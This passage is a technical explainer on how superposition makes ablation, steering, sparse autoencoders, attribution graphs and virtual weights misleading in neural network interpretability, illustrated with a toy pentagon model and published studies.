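A researcher who sees feature 2 active would naturally test whether it is the cause by removing its direction from the layer. Since h lies entirely along W_2, this sets h to zero. The output for feature 2 disappears and no other output changes, as we would expect if feature 2 were the cause, so the test supports the wrong explanation.

In a toy model, we know that features 1 and 3 were present, so we can subtract feature 1's contribution instead. With only feature 3 left, its output rises from 0 to 0.691. Feature 1 suppresses feature 3 on this input, but only because the two share a plane. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that feature 1 suppresses feature 3 without knowing about the shared plane.

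The effects of removing features also don't add. Removing feature 1 lowers the output for feature 2 by 0.309, and so does removing feature 3. Removing both lowers it by 0.309, not 0.618. Removing feature 1 raises the output for feature 3 by 0.691, and removing feature 3 leaves it unchanged, but removing both also leaves it unchanged. The effects on the raw readouts do add exactly, since the readouts are weighted sums. The effects on the outputs don't, because of the bias and the ReLU, so a list of single-feature effects doesn't predict what happens when we remove several features.

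The same collision affects steering. If only feature 3 is present and we add W_1 to the layer, we get the same state as before, so a false feature 2 appears at 0.309 and feature 3 disappears. Feature 1, which we were trying to turn on, stays at zero. Changing the strength doesn't solve this. Between about 0.85 and 1.12 times W_1, feature 2 is the only output. At twice W_1, feature 1 is at 0.882, but feature 2 has grown to 0.618. On an empty layer, the same steering vector at strength 1 produces only feature 1.

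### Removing a neuron

Researchers often ablate neurons because, unlike feature directions, they are easy to locate. Let W_1 = (1, 0), so that the first neuron's value is 1 when only feature 1 is active. Its value is 0.309 when only feature 2 or 5 is active, and −0.809 when only feature 3 or 4 is active. Someone who looked at the inputs that activate it most would label it the feature 1 neuron.

When only feature 2 is present, the layer's activations are (0.309, 0.951). Setting the first neuron to zero lowers the output for feature 2 from 0.691 to 0.595 and raises the output for feature 3 from 0 to 0.250. The largest effect is therefore on a feature that was absent from the input. Anyone relying on the neuron's label would also wrongly conclude that feature 1, which was absent too, had been suppressing feature 3.

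Feature 3's readout was originally −0.809 × 0.309 + 0.588 × 0.951 = −0.250 + 0.559 = 0.309, which the bias cancelled. Zeroing the first neuron removed the −0.250, leaving 0.559, so feature 3 appeared in the output. This is spillover, where an intervention aimed at one feature changes the readout of others. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes it as a direct consequence of features competing for the same directions.

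| Input and intervention | Layer | Outputs for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 | (0.191, 0.588) | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 3, then remove feature 1 | (−0.809, 0.588) | 0, 0, 0.691, 0, 0 |
| Feature 3, then add W_1 | (0.191, 0.588) | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |
| Feature 2 | (0.309, 0.951) | 0, 0.691, 0, 0, 0 |
| Feature 2, then zero the first neuron | (0, 0.951) | 0, 0.595, 0.250, 0, 0 |

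Ablation here leaves the layer in an ordinary state, (0, 0.951), which it would also hold if features 2 and 3 were present at 0.809 and 0.309. The false feature therefore can't be explained by the common worry that ablation puts a network in a state it would never normally reach. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews evidence for this worry and notes that replacing a unit's activation with its average, instead of zero, partly helps. That would change nothing here, because the average activation in a symmetric pentagon is already zero.

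The result also depends on the pentagon's arbitrary orientation. If we rotate it by 18 degrees, W_2 becomes (0, 1), and zeroing the first neuron has no effect when only feature 2 is active. The unablated network gives the same outputs in both orientations because no ReLU acts on this layer. Without a privileged basis, we therefore learn little about the features by zeroing a single coordinate.

In trained language models too, masking the neurons most associated with one concept also damages other concepts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* with each of the three methods they used to choose the neurons. In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 30%. Some of the excess may come from neurons that are strongly active on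 almost any text, so the overlap alone doesn't show that each shared neuron encodes both concepts.

Haider and colleagues also found that the same neuron's values tend to fall in different ranges for different concepts. Masking a neuron only when its value fell in the target concept's range reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points. In the pentagon, this method would separate feature 1 from the others on single-feature inputs, because only feature 1 sets the first neuron to 1. It could not separate feature 2 from feature 5, because both set that neuron to 0.309.

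Ablating a neuron can damage two behaviours for a simpler reason than overlapping features. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), ablating neurons that didn't distinguish the senses of "match" hurt both senses equally, while ablating neurons that did was 5.5 times more targeted. A neuron that responds to "match" in any sense may represent a single feature, the word itself, and we would expect removing it to affect every sense.

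### Inputs that no readout can separate

The failure is most complete in the triangle, where three features have directions 120 degrees apart. When all three are equally active, they cancel and leave the layer in the same state as an input with no active features. They cancel whatever value they share, so the error grows without limit as the three features get stronger.

No feature appears to be active, so a researcher has no reason to ablate anything. If we use our knowledge of the toy model to remove any one of the three features, the other two appear at 0.5 each (with no bias). The three features, which the readouts had missed, now look as if they inhibit one another.

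Before the toy models, Bowers and colleagues (2014) described this problem in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* as the "superposition catastrophe". When several items are active at once over the same units, their patterns can blend into an ambiguous one. The researchers trained a recurrent network to hold several words at the same time, and it learned units dedicated to single letters and words. It learned more of these units when it had to hold more words at once. Toy networks likewise share dimensions less when more features are active at once.

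### When the errors are rare

Sparsity makes some of these errors rare but does not affect others. The table gives rough rates for the pentagon when each feature is independently active with a small probability p.

| Error | What causes it in the pentagon | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| False presence | Both neighbours of an absent feature are active | About p² of all inputs, for each feature |
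| Missed presence through interference | A feature is active along with one that isn't its neighbour | About 2p of the inputs containing the feature |
| Missed presence through the bias | A feature is active alone with a value below 0.309 | Does not depend on co-activation |
| Failure to add up | Interacting features are active together | About p² of all inputs, for each pair |
| Spillover | An intervention changes a shared neuron or direction | Does not depend on co-activation |

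At p = 0.05 with on-off features, feature 2 is present on 5% of inputs and the output falsely indicates it on about 0.2%, so between 4% and 5% of its positive outputs are false. Missed features are more common than the p² in the loss might suggest, because feature 3 or feature 4 is also present on 9.75% of the inputs that contain feature 1. With graded values drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a feature that appears alone also falls below the bias 31% of the time, however rare it is, so a trained network would probably have a smaller bias.

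Spillover remains common because the intervention can itself cause a collision. The pentagon works well when one feature is active, but adding W_1 to an input that already contains another feature makes two, and the two collide for half of the possible partners. Zeroing the first neuron switches on an absent feature at 0.250 whenever feature 2, 3, 4 or 5 is alone. A network can therefore recover its features reliably on almost all normal inputs and still give misleading results in most of the experiments we run on it.

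Wider layers make accidental collisions less likely. Random unit directions in m dimensions typically have dot products of magnitude about 1/√m, with mixed signs. With 1,000 dimensions and 50 fully active features, the other 49 features each contribute about 0.03 to a readout. Because the signs mostly cancel, their total is typically about 0.22, compared with a signal of 1. If all 49 contributions had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.5, more than the signal itself. That is extremely unlikely when the active features are chosen at random, but features in real data don't occur at random.

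Suppose the features of the pentagon stay as sparse as before and only their correlation changes, so that features 1 and 3 always occur together, on 5% of inputs. Feature 2's output is then falsely positive on about 4.3% of inputs, which is nearly half of the times it is positive.

Training would normally work against this, since networks tend to place features at right angles if they occur together. When the networks of Elhage and colleagues didn't have room for that, correlated features ended up side by side. This avoids collisions in the pentagon, where features 1 and 2 together give outputs of 1 each and 0 for the others. But training can only arrange features around the correlations in its data, so the collisions return if features 1 and 3 rarely occurred together in training but often do in the inputs a researcher studies.

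A layer with very few dimensions may also merge correlated features. If two features a and b must share one direction, Elhage and colleagues found that the network stores (a + b)/√2 and drops the difference. Feature a alone then gives a reading of 0.5 on both. Inferring that both are present is usually right if they nearly always occur together, but when only one occurs, the other is falsely read as present. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al., 2026) shows more generally that overlap between correlated features can reinforce the signal, so counting all cross-talk as error would overstate the problem.

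### What averages hide

Researchers usually judge explanations by their average performance over a dataset, which gives rare collisions little weight. Suppose we remove feature 1 from every pentagon input that contains it, at p = 0.05 with on-off features. On average, feature 1's output falls by about 0.65 and feature 3's rises by about 0.03. That rise comes mostly from a few inputs on which feature 3 goes from invisible to fully visible, but the average makes this side effect of the ablation look negligible.

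Averages can also combine opposite effects. Zeroing the first neuron raises feature 3's output by 0.250 when only feature 2 is present, and lowers it by about 0.65 when only feature 3 is present. If the two inputs are equally common, the average effect is −0.20, which matches neither case. Looking at the strongest examples doesn't reveal false presence, because the false output of 0.309 ranks far below the 0.691 or more that feature 2 usually gives when it is present.

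Circuit tests show how much an average can hide in a trained model. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. To test one, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the network still performs the task. A much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

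uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared this circuit with the full model on a million pairs of inputs, each consisting of a sentence and a second one that supplied the replacement activations. They measured the gap between the two sets of predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The average was 5.15 and the worst case 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A circuit for a different task, choosing a later year, held up much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the model's.

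*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the hand-built circuit for the Mary-and-John task reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors, although it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right. The circuit still scored 0.956 on a standard measure of average faithfulness, where 1 means matching the model. In one of the paper's test sets, the model was wrong on 225 of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit could miss every error and still agree with the model on 99% of prompts.

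Errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. This could explain part of the gap, but the gap remained for every circuit on this task when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers. They also restored 63 omitted combinations of component and text position, which raised error reproduction from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had left out parts that mattered on particular inputs. Neither set of tests shows that superposition was responsible, but both show that an explanation can be accurate on average and still be wrong about individual cases.

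### Ablating an attention head with several jobs

These circuits consist mostly of attention heads, the parts of a transformer (the usual language model architecture) that move information between positions in a text. Like the pentagon's first neuron, a head can do several things, so ablating it raises the same question.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied for its role in tracking the width of a line of text. On a broader range of text, the head was found to link each line break to an earlier one, the pieces of long words (such as "interpret" and "ability" in "interpretability"), and the two pieces of years such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776". Someone who knew only the line-width label might ablate the head, see the model get worse with dates, and conclude that the model uses line width to process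 them.

Kadem and Zheng write that ablation then shows that the head is important, "but not what function it serves". Conversely, *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) points out that a single function may be spread over several heads. Removing one of them could then have little effect even if the function matters.

Ablating heads together can also have a different effect from the sum of ablating each one separately. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing a group of eleven heads in GPT-2 small reduced the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 predicted by adding their separate effects. For a random group of the same size, the separate effects added up approximately. The cause was backup heads, which take over when the main ones are gone, rather than overlapping features. We can therefore infer from non-additive effects that components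 interact, but not why they do.

An attention head with several jobs doesn't necessarily involve superposition either. A neuron in the layers between attention layers writes its output along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. An attention head can write along many directions. Luger and colleagues point out that their head could write line breaks, words and years along separate directions, so later layers could distinguish them using only its output. They haven't determined whether it does.

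If the head's behaviours don't overlap, removing the whole head is too coarse, and a researcher could remove one behaviour at a time. If they do overlap, even that could produce the false effects of the pentagon. Luger and colleagues suggest trying to split such a head into three, each with one behaviour, and checking that together they reproduce the original head's output.

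## The view that features are separate and interference is noise

Explanations of the pentagon's behaviour were wrong even though its five features were separate in the data. Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that real trained networks are similarly "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the imaginary larger network, every feature has its own neuron, few neurons are active at once, and no feature interferes with another. The observed network does roughly the same work with fewer neurons because its features have overlapping directions, and the resulting interference is the noise.

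If this view is right, misattributions like those of the "cat detector" come from describing the network in the wrong units, and they can be fixed by finding the features and describing the network in terms of them.

Elhage and colleagues count any method that lists all of a network's features as a solution to superposition. With the full list, one could convert the activations into those of the larger network and study that network instead. Their motive was safety, because testing examples can't show that a model will never deceive anyone, while a complete list of its features might support claims about everything it can do. They don't expect to find a model with no features for deception, since a model of the world needs to represent deception. A more realistic claim would be that those features play no part in certain circuits.

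### Computing with shared neurons

The toy networks described so far only store features and read them back. To simulate a larger network, a small one must also compute with features while they overlap. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a small network can do this by training one with 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The larger network would therefore need 200 neurons, and 40 neurons used this way would cover only 20 features.

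More neurons became polysemantic as the features became sparser, which also happened in the earlier network with a ReLU on its hidden layer. When each feature was active on one input in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

In one of these networks, some weights limited interference. Suppose a neuron reads feature a with weight 2 and feature b with weight −1/2, and its output weights are 1/2 for a and 2 for b. Each feature's own output is then correct, since a = 1 gives 2 × 1/2 = 1 and b = −1 gives 1/2 × 2 = 1. But a = 1 also adds 4 to the output for b, while b = −1 adds only 1/4 to the output for a. A second neuron fixes the larger error by pushing the output for b far down whenever a is active, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

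Here a neuron exists partly to cancel interference, which fits the idea that interference is noise. However, the task guaranteed this because the target outputs were 100 separate absolute values, and any effect of one feature on another's output counted as an error.

### Recovering many features from few dimensions

The hope of finding the features rests on compressed sensing. Normally we can't recover n numbers from m weighted sums if m is smaller than n, but knowing that most of the numbers are zero can make it possible.

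Suppose two different sets of feature values, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activations h. Their difference then produces zero activations and has at most 2k nonzero entries. This requires some group of 2k or fewer feature directions to be linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If no such group exists, only one set of feature values with at most k nonzero entries can produce h. In the pentagon, any two directions are independent, so we can always recover a single active feature. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, which is why features 1 and 3 together could produce the same activations as feature 2.

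Searching every combination of features for the sparsest explanation takes far too long when there are many features. Practical methods instead look for the explanation with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is usually also the sparsest if the directions are well spread out. These methods need roughly k log(n/k) dimensions, which came to a few hundred in Guo and colleagues' example, where 50 of 10,000 features were active. Shi and colleagues contrast this with a single linear readout that works for every combination of active features. That readout needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features, or something like 2,500 in the same example.

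The formula also implies a limit on how many features a layer can hold. If each feature is active with probability p, then k is about pn, and the required width is proportional to n × p log(1/p). Ignoring the constant, this allows about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and about 145 at p = 0.001. A layer can hold more features if they are rarer, but for a given p the number of features grows only in proportion to the width.

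All this assumes that we know the feature directions, which we don't in a trained network. We have to learn the directions and the values together from a large set of activations, which is called dictionary learning or sparse coding. Sparsity can help to identify the directions too. Suppose the features of the pentagon appear one at a time with value 1. Five units along the true directions can describe every input with a total activity of 1. Four units pointing both ways along the two axes can also describe every input exactly, but their total activity averages about 1.26. Minimizing total activity therefore selects the true directions.

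The same preference for low total activity can lead the method to the wrong cause. When features 1 and 3 are both present at value 1, the true description has a total activity of 2, but feature 2 alone produces the same activations at a value of 0.618. The method will therefore report snow when the photograph contains wheels and fur. Defenders of this view can reply that such collisions are rare in wide layers, at least when the features aren't correlated.

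### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most widely used tool for this job is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a layer of the network under study. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents it as a form of dictionary learning. The autoencoder has many more units, called latents, than the layer has dimensions, and each latent is an estimate of a feature.

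The encoder turns the activations h into latent values, and the decoder turns these back into an estimate of h:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · h + c_i)

ĥ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here e_i is the direction the encoder uses to detect latent i, c_i is its bias, and d_i is the direction the decoder adds when the latent is active. The vector b is a constant offset. Researchers treat d_i as the estimated feature direction. e_i can differ from d_i, which lets the encoder reduce interference from other features.

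Training adjusts all of these to reduce the following loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty (on the sum of absolute values), which pushes most latents to zero. λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Without the length ‖d_i‖ in the penalty, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every f_i and lengthening every d_i to match, which would not make the latents any sparser.

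An L1 penalty also shrinks latents that should be active. If a single latent of unit length and value f reconstructs a feature of value a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of value 1 comes out as 0.9, and any value below 0.1 becomes 0. TopK selection avoids this by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest latent values on each input and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises only the reconstruction error. However, simple and complicated inputs get the same number of active latents, unless some of the k values are zero.

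In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several stronger methods for recovering features. They preferred the sparse autoencoder partly because it can handle billions of examples and partly because it is weak. A stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot read from its activations, whereas an encoder with one linear step and a ReLU is about as powerful as the network's own layers.

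### What the early autoencoders found

Bricken and colleagues worked with a transformer that had a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from this layer, and mostly studied one with 4,096 latents.

One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the latent was active. That share was 98% where the latent's activation was high and 25% where it was barely active. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone looking only at neurons would have missed the feature.

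Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and the only predictions that improved were for punctuation shared with other scripts. Setting several such latents to high values made the model generate the corresponding kind of text. These results are stronger evidence than the activation patterns because the autoencoder was trained without information about how the activations affected the model's output, so its training could not have selected latents for their sensible effects.

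The Arabic latent was a hand-picked example. To check more typical ones, one of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer with a different random starting point also had an Arabic latent, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. This suggests the features aren't accidents of one training run. Still, Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

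In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents, but 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or word pieces). On average, fewer than 300 were active on each token.

Some of these latents had abstract meanings. One responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not to spelling mistakes in English. Forcing it to three times its highest normal value made the model report an error in correct code. Forcing it to a large negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Another latent responded to functions that add numbers. Forcing it on made the model state that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3, and that the function adds its inputs. Forcing a latent for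 the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge.

The researchers had labelled these latents by looking at when they were active. Steering had matching effects in contexts where the latents were normally inactive, which is good evidence for the labels. But most of the effects appeared when the latents were set to several times their normal maximum. They show what a direction can do at that strength, and its ordinary contribution may be different.

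The list of features was also far from complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an autoencoder would need about a billion active latents to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. A complete list therefore seems to require a great deal of compute, although a model can also represent a rare concept by combining more common ones.

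### Tracing one prompt at a time

A list of features doesn't show how they interact. To complete "the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", a model may first infer California from the player and then Sacramento from California. Attribution graphs are meant to show such steps. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, builds them from a replacement model, which uses sparse, more interpretable components in place of the original model's neurons.

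The main component is a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input rather than reconstructing the layer's activations as an autoencoder does. A transcoder's latents therefore describe what the layer computes. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that separate transcoders for each layer would tend to learn the same feature repeatedly, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once.

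For a given prompt, the method records which latents are active and fixes the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The input to each latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, from the words of the prompt and from an error term for what the transcoder failed to capture. The graph shows only the largest contributions, as arrows. In a 2025 companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

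This is an impressive result for a commercial model, but each graph explains the model's output on only one prompt and takes the attention patterns as given. General rules would have to come from the weights between latents, which are noisy, partly because some are interference weights that connect features only because those features share dimensions.

The arrows can also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model of true-or-false logic whose real circuit is known. In that model, a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of direct connections, which produces the same output but omits the intermediate steps. In the Kobe Bryant example, the graph would connect the player straight to Sacramento and leave out California. Training might favour this because one early latent that writes to many layers incurs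 a smaller sparsity penalty than a chain of latents.

### Training networks with less superposition

We could train networks to have little superposition instead of recovering features afterwards. Elhage and colleagues found this easy in the toy models, where adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition but raises the loss. They expected the increase to be large in language models, which store information about many things that come up less than once in a million words.

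Bricken and colleagues later trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but many neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Language models are trained to reduce this kind of loss, so training can favour a neuron that responds to two features over one that responds to a single feature. Bricken and colleagues concluded that making activations sparse would not produce fully interpretable language models.

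In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI then tried making the weights sparse instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few places, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons.

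The circuit for a task was the smallest set of parts found that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

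A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both changes caused the model to make mistakes. This is strong evidence because the explanation predicted mistakes that nobody had used to find the circuit, and diluting the average also caused mistakes in the complete model.

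Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Some parts of the sparse models also remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that wider models might fix this, or that a small amount of superposition might be useful in itself.

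*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) questions whether the small circuits are the ones the models use. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search method could also find circuits that weren't there. Drori searched for a circuit that follows a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is", which makes no sense in English. The search found one that was more than 95% accurate and used about 30 parts. The circuit for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" used about 10.

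Parts could also change their function. One unit responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the extracted circuit. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, so they failed whenever both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences.

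Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Some of the trouble may also come from setting removed parts to zero in these experiments, where Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori notes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 parts for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The objection is weakest against the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted how the full model would fail.

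### What should be true if interference is noise

One testable prediction of this view is that a latent's label should also describe the effects of intervening on it. If a latent is active on Arabic text, removing it should make the model worse at predicting Arabic and little else, and adding it should make Arabic output more likely. This should hold at normal strengths and on inputs unlike those used to choose the label. If a latent regularly had unrelated effects, that would be evidence against either the recovered direction or the view itself.

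The effects of removing features should also nearly add. If removing one feature lowers the input to a later feature by 0.3 and removing another lowers it by 0.2, removing both should lower it by about 0.5. The final output is a looser test because the larger network has nonlinear steps of its own. For example, a car neuron in that network might fire only when both wheels and windows are present. But we should be able to explain any large departure from addition by such a connection between named features. In Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between a linear estimate of each latent's effect and the actual effect of removing it. This suggests that single effects are often close to linear, but it doesn't test what happens when two latents are removed together.

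Finally, removing interference should leave behaviour intact or improve it, since the larger network does the same work without the noise. Bricken and colleagues came close to testing this by replacing their layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. On this view, much of the missing 21% comes from features that the autoencoder hadn't found, and an autoencoder with 131,072 latents did raise the figure to 94.5%. But if the model uses interference, a larger autoencoder should also get better at reproducing it, so a more direct test would remove the interference and keep the features.

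## The view that correct features still leave misleading connections

On this view, we need to recover a network's features, but the connections between them can mislead us even if we know every feature exactly. To find the rules that connect the features, we have to read the virtual weights, which we get by multiplying the weight matrices on the direct path from one feature to another. When features share dimensions, training can't set these weights separately, so some of them connect unrelated features.

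### Why the weights have to share too

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues multiplies its input by W and then by Wᵀ, so its virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. The entry W_i · W_j is the strength of the connection from feature j to the output for feature i. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, the 2,000 numbers in W determine all 10,000 entries of WᵀW. If training changes one feature's direction, that feature's connections to many others change at once. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this weight superposition. Interference weights are the resulting connections that are useless or harmful.

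Interference cannot fall below a certain minimum. If all 100 directions have length 1, the squares of the 100 wanted connections, from each feature to its own output, add up to 100. Under the lower limit from Shi and colleagues, n(n − m)/m, the squares of the other 9,900 connections add up to at least 400. At that limit, an unwanted connection typically has a size of only about 0.2, but there are 99 of them for every wanted one.

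In the pentagon, the task needs only five connections, one from each feature to itself, each with a weight of 1. But WᵀW also contains ten weights of 0.309 between neighbouring features and ten of −0.809 between non-neighbours. Someone who read these weights as rules would conclude that feature 1 strongly inhibits features 3 and 4, although the task contains no such rule.

If the features are on-off, rare and independent, the network works better when we delete only the weight of −0.809 from feature 1 to the output for feature 3. When feature 1 is active alone, nothing changes, because the output for feature 3 is zero either way. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the output for feature 3 rises from 0 to 0.691, closer to the correct value of 1.

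When features 1 and 2 are active together, the weight of 0.309 from feature 1 to the output for feature 2 offsets the negative bias and brings that output to exactly 1. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the same weight helps produce the false reading of 0.309 for feature 2. The two cases are equally common, and the weight lowers the squared error in the first by as much as it raises it in the second, so on average it makes almost no difference.

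### The toy model as a set of copying circuits

Olah and colleagues reinterpreted the toy model of feature storage as a model of circuits. They imagined a larger network with 100 circuits, each copying one feature from the input to the output. The larger network's weights form the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. The small network has to copy the same 100 features through 20 dimensions.

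In their basic version, each feature was active with probability 0.02, so an input had two active features on average. They stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from a real language model. They describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like a few minutes of experiments shown at a lab meeting.

The note gives two main definitions of interference. The first is the observed virtual weight minus an ideal weight, which is roughly the value that training would reach if it could adjust every virtual weight freely. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if ablating it does not raise the loss, and real if it does.

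These definitions can disagree. If a feature's connection to its own output is 0.8 and the ideal is 1, the weight contains −0.2 of interference when compared with the ideal, but it is real under the loss test. In the pentagon, the ideal connection from feature 1 to feature 2 is zero, so the observed 0.309 is all interference by that comparison. But if those two features often occurred together, the weight would correct the bias more often than it caused false readings, and it would be real under the loss test.

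### Comparing two training runs

Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random seed and plotted each virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both. The interference weights were independent, so the size of a connection in one network did not help predict its size in the other. With full training, the interference weights became more structured but still differed between the networks, while the real weights matched perfectly.

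The Anthropic team had seen a similar pattern in the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues. There, the virtual weights connected each latent to the logits, the scores a language model gives to every possible next token. Plots comparing these weights across two separately trained models first led the team to suspect that some were interference. The toy model can't prove that this explains the transformer's pattern, but it shows that weight superposition is enough to produce it.

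Agreement between runs doesn't reliably show that a weight is real, though. In some other versions of the toy model, both runs learned the same arrangement of features. Interference weights would then agree as well, so they would pass the test even though they aren't real.

The note also covers correlated features. Olah and colleagues made two sets of 100 features and let only one set be active on any input. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. We would expect this, because interference between features that never occur together doesn't increase the training loss. But it makes the weights harder to interpret, since some of the strongest connections link features that are never active together.

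### When size doesn't separate real weights from interference

Interference weights are not always small, so we can't remove them just by ignoring every weight below some threshold. For example, one of the latents found by Bricken and colleagues responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Some of its connections to plausible base64 tokens are no larger than its connections to implausible ones.

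To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with a harder one, computing y = ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a matrix of real connections between different features and v is a constant of −0.1. The network had 128 features and 16 dimensions, and used one matrix to compress the input and a separate one to read it back out. Each feature was active with probability 0.3. The features were divided into eight blocks, and within a block each possible connection existed with probability 0.1 and had a strength between 0 and 1. This gives about 205 real connections on average, out of 16,384 virtual weights.

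Real and interference weights now overlapped in size, partly because the design drew strengths evenly between 0 and 1, so some were close to zero. The researchers also had trouble getting a version with the properties they wanted, and the one they settled on kept them only before training had fully converged. So the harder model shows that the overlap can happen, but we can't use it to estimate how common it is.

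Both definitions of interference take too much compute to apply to every weight of a large model. Ten million latents have 100 trillion possible connections between them, and we would need to train or ablate each one. Olah and colleagues therefore tried four scores that take less compute.

| Heuristic | Score for the weight U_ij from feature j to output i |
|---|---|
| Weight size | U_ij itself |
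| Expected attribution | U_ij times the average of x_j, counting x_j as zero whenever output i is off |
| Target-weighted attribution | U_ij times the average of x_j, with inputs counting more when output i is large |
| Frequency | How often feature j and output i are active together |

A weight counted as real if ablating it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and the test measured how well each score picked out the real weights. The results looked much more promising when measured by the share of the total loss effect recovered instead of the number of weights. This change is sensible because missing one important connection does more damage than missing many trivial ones.

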